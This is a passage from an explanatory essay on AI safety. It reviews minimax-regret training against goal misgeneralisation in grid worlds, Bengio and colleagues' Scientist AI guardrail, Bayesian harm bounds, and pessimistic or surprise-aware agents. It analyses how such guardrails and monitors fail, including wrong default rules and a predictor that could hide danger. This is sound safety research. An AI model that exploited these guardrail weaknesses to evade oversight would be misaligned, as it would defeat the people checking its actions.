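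The idea was tested in three small grid worlds. One was the maze with cheese usually in the corner, and another had cheese usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good habit, but the test levels had ten keys and only three chests.

| World | Share of distinguishing cases that ordinary training needed |
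|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% |

In the first world, every regret-based method the researchers tried succeeded when 1% of cases were distinguishing. The most advanced adversary, which edited mazes as well as replaying them, remained robust in all three worlds down to one distinguishing case in 100,000. However, the researchers helped it by supplying the exact best reward for each maze.

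In practice, a developer usually has to estimate the best achievable score. When the same adversary used the agent's best score so far as its estimate, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom got a high score there by luck, and the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two assumptions behind the approach: developers can train the agent in distinguishing cases once they find them, and the reward in those cases is correct. The first assumption fails if no available maze has the cheese elsewhere. When the original mazes included no distinguishing cases, the method worked only if the adversary's edits could create some. The method would also fail in a simulator with the wrong rule built in, because an agent trained where 111 always gives live would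 learn to fill the ring.

The second assumption fails when nobody has decided what the goal means. An adversary could produce any number of rings with half-live cells, but someone would still have to decide whether those cells count. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods might treat the goal as uncertain in such cases instead of trusting the reward.

### Keeping several theories in play

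*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes separating prediction from action, in a system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by weighing those theories. The system has no goals to pursue in the world. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's proposed action might do and decides whether to allow it.

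Holding several theories is meant to keep planners from chasing what *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls "false treasures", which exist only in an overconfident model.

How cautiously should a guardrail use its theories? Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. An average of their harm estimates can be too low if the right member is in the minority. The highest estimate can't be lower than the right member's, but it lets any member veto an action, however implausible that member's theory is. They therefore weight each theory τ by its plausibility and use the harm estimate of the one with the highest value of

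P(τ | data) × P(harm | τ, action).

Given enough independent observations from a fixed source, this estimate is provably at least as high as the true probability of harm, as long as the true theory has a nonzero prior probability.

The proof also assumes that any two theories predict different distributions of observations. This assumption fails for unexercised rules, because all sixteen tables predict the same spaced rows. Suppose Rule 4 is true but has a posterior of only 1%. It predicts that filling the ring will certainly kill everything, so its score is 0.01. Rule 204 has the other 99% and predicts a 2% chance of an unrelated accident, so its score is 0.0198. The guardrail therefore uses Rule 204's estimate of 2% when the true probability is 100%. More spaced rows will not change either score.

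One way around this is to keep every theory whose probability is above some minimum and use the highest harm estimate among them. An inequality in Cohen and Hutter's proof shows how low the minimum should be. The true theory has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior probability, whatever the data leave out. But a low minimum keeps many theories, some of which will predict harm from safe actions.

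*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The predictor learns from statements that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it explains what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer. Raising the risk from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, while raising it from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 adds about 2.3, so the guardrail can withhold an answer even when the risk is small.

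The paper's safety theorem is about whether training might produce a predictor that hides danger. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that serious harm would usually take many coordinated underestimates, and that predictors with such a pattern are rare. In their example, a chatbot guardrail would have to make 10,000 specific errors to cause a particular disaster. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence, and they have not yet measured how rare dangerous predictors are.

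I think unexercised rules are a reason to worry about that rarity. A network that has learned Rule 204 by default will underestimate the danger of every plan that packs live cells together. One wrong rule produces all those errors without a hidden goal to coordinate them. The paper compares the predictor with the ideal posterior, so if that posterior also favours Rule 204, the theorem doesn't count the errors. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues put mistakes due to missing data outside the theorem's scope. They also acknowledge that the predictor may be overconfident on some questions, and compare this to established theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions.

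The guardrail also treats giving no answer as the cautious choice, which is wrong if inaction is dangerous. Someone still has to specify what counts as harm, though having the system consider several interpretations can help. If the system is unsure whether a half-live cell counts as live, it can withhold approval from a plan that is good under only one of the two definitions.

Worden's broader objection, in *AI and World Models* (2026), is that a guardrail has to predict what people will do as well as what objects will do, since many harms from AI are social. He suspects that Bengio and his co-authors intend this but notes that they do not define the scope of their world model. He also argues that nobody can extrapolate safely from tests of a large neural network, and wants world models written as ordinary software that people can analyse. Gaps in such a model would be easier to find, but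 they would still need to be filled.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, researchers were still building Scientist AI in November 2026. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), by LawZero, the non-profit behind the project, describes the safety argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. In July, LawZero (2026) also announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

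### When the true rule is not on the list

All four responses are harder if no person or program has represented the rule that turns out to matter. Pessimism can still work in that case. Cohen and Hutter's agent can avoid an event as long as it has a model in which the event ends all reward, even if none of its models describes the event's real effect. An agent that can describe "two live cells touch" can therefore avoid touching cells even if it has no model of Rule 4. But if its designer has assumed that a cell's next state depends only on its current state, Rule 204 is the only candidate left, and the agent fills the ring for any value of β.

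Minimax-regret training has no comparable protection. The adversary can search only the cases its simulator can produce, and it measures regret with the reward it was given. A committee of theories can also fail if it doesn't include the correct one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that the posterior would then settle on the theories closest to the truth, but closeness here is measured on the kind of data the system has seen.

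A contained test shows the actual outcome, even if no candidate predicted it. If the block of three live cells spreads, the agent learns that outcomes depend on more than three cells, but it learns this because the barrier has failed. The agent will run the test only if something has already made it curious about touching cells.

An agent could also allow explicitly for surprises. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that gives each action a probability of producing something it can't explain, and puts a value on having to abandon its current beliefs. Suppose the agent expects filling the ring to produce twelve live cells if there is no surprise, but thinks a surprise would be as bad as losing a hundred. It will prefer the four certain cells if the chance of a surprise is above about 7%. If it thinks a surprise would be worth twenty cells because of what it would learn, it will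 fill the ring however likely a surprise is. The agent can't learn from the spaced rows which of these values is right, and as with the catch-all, they give it little evidence of how likely a surprise is.
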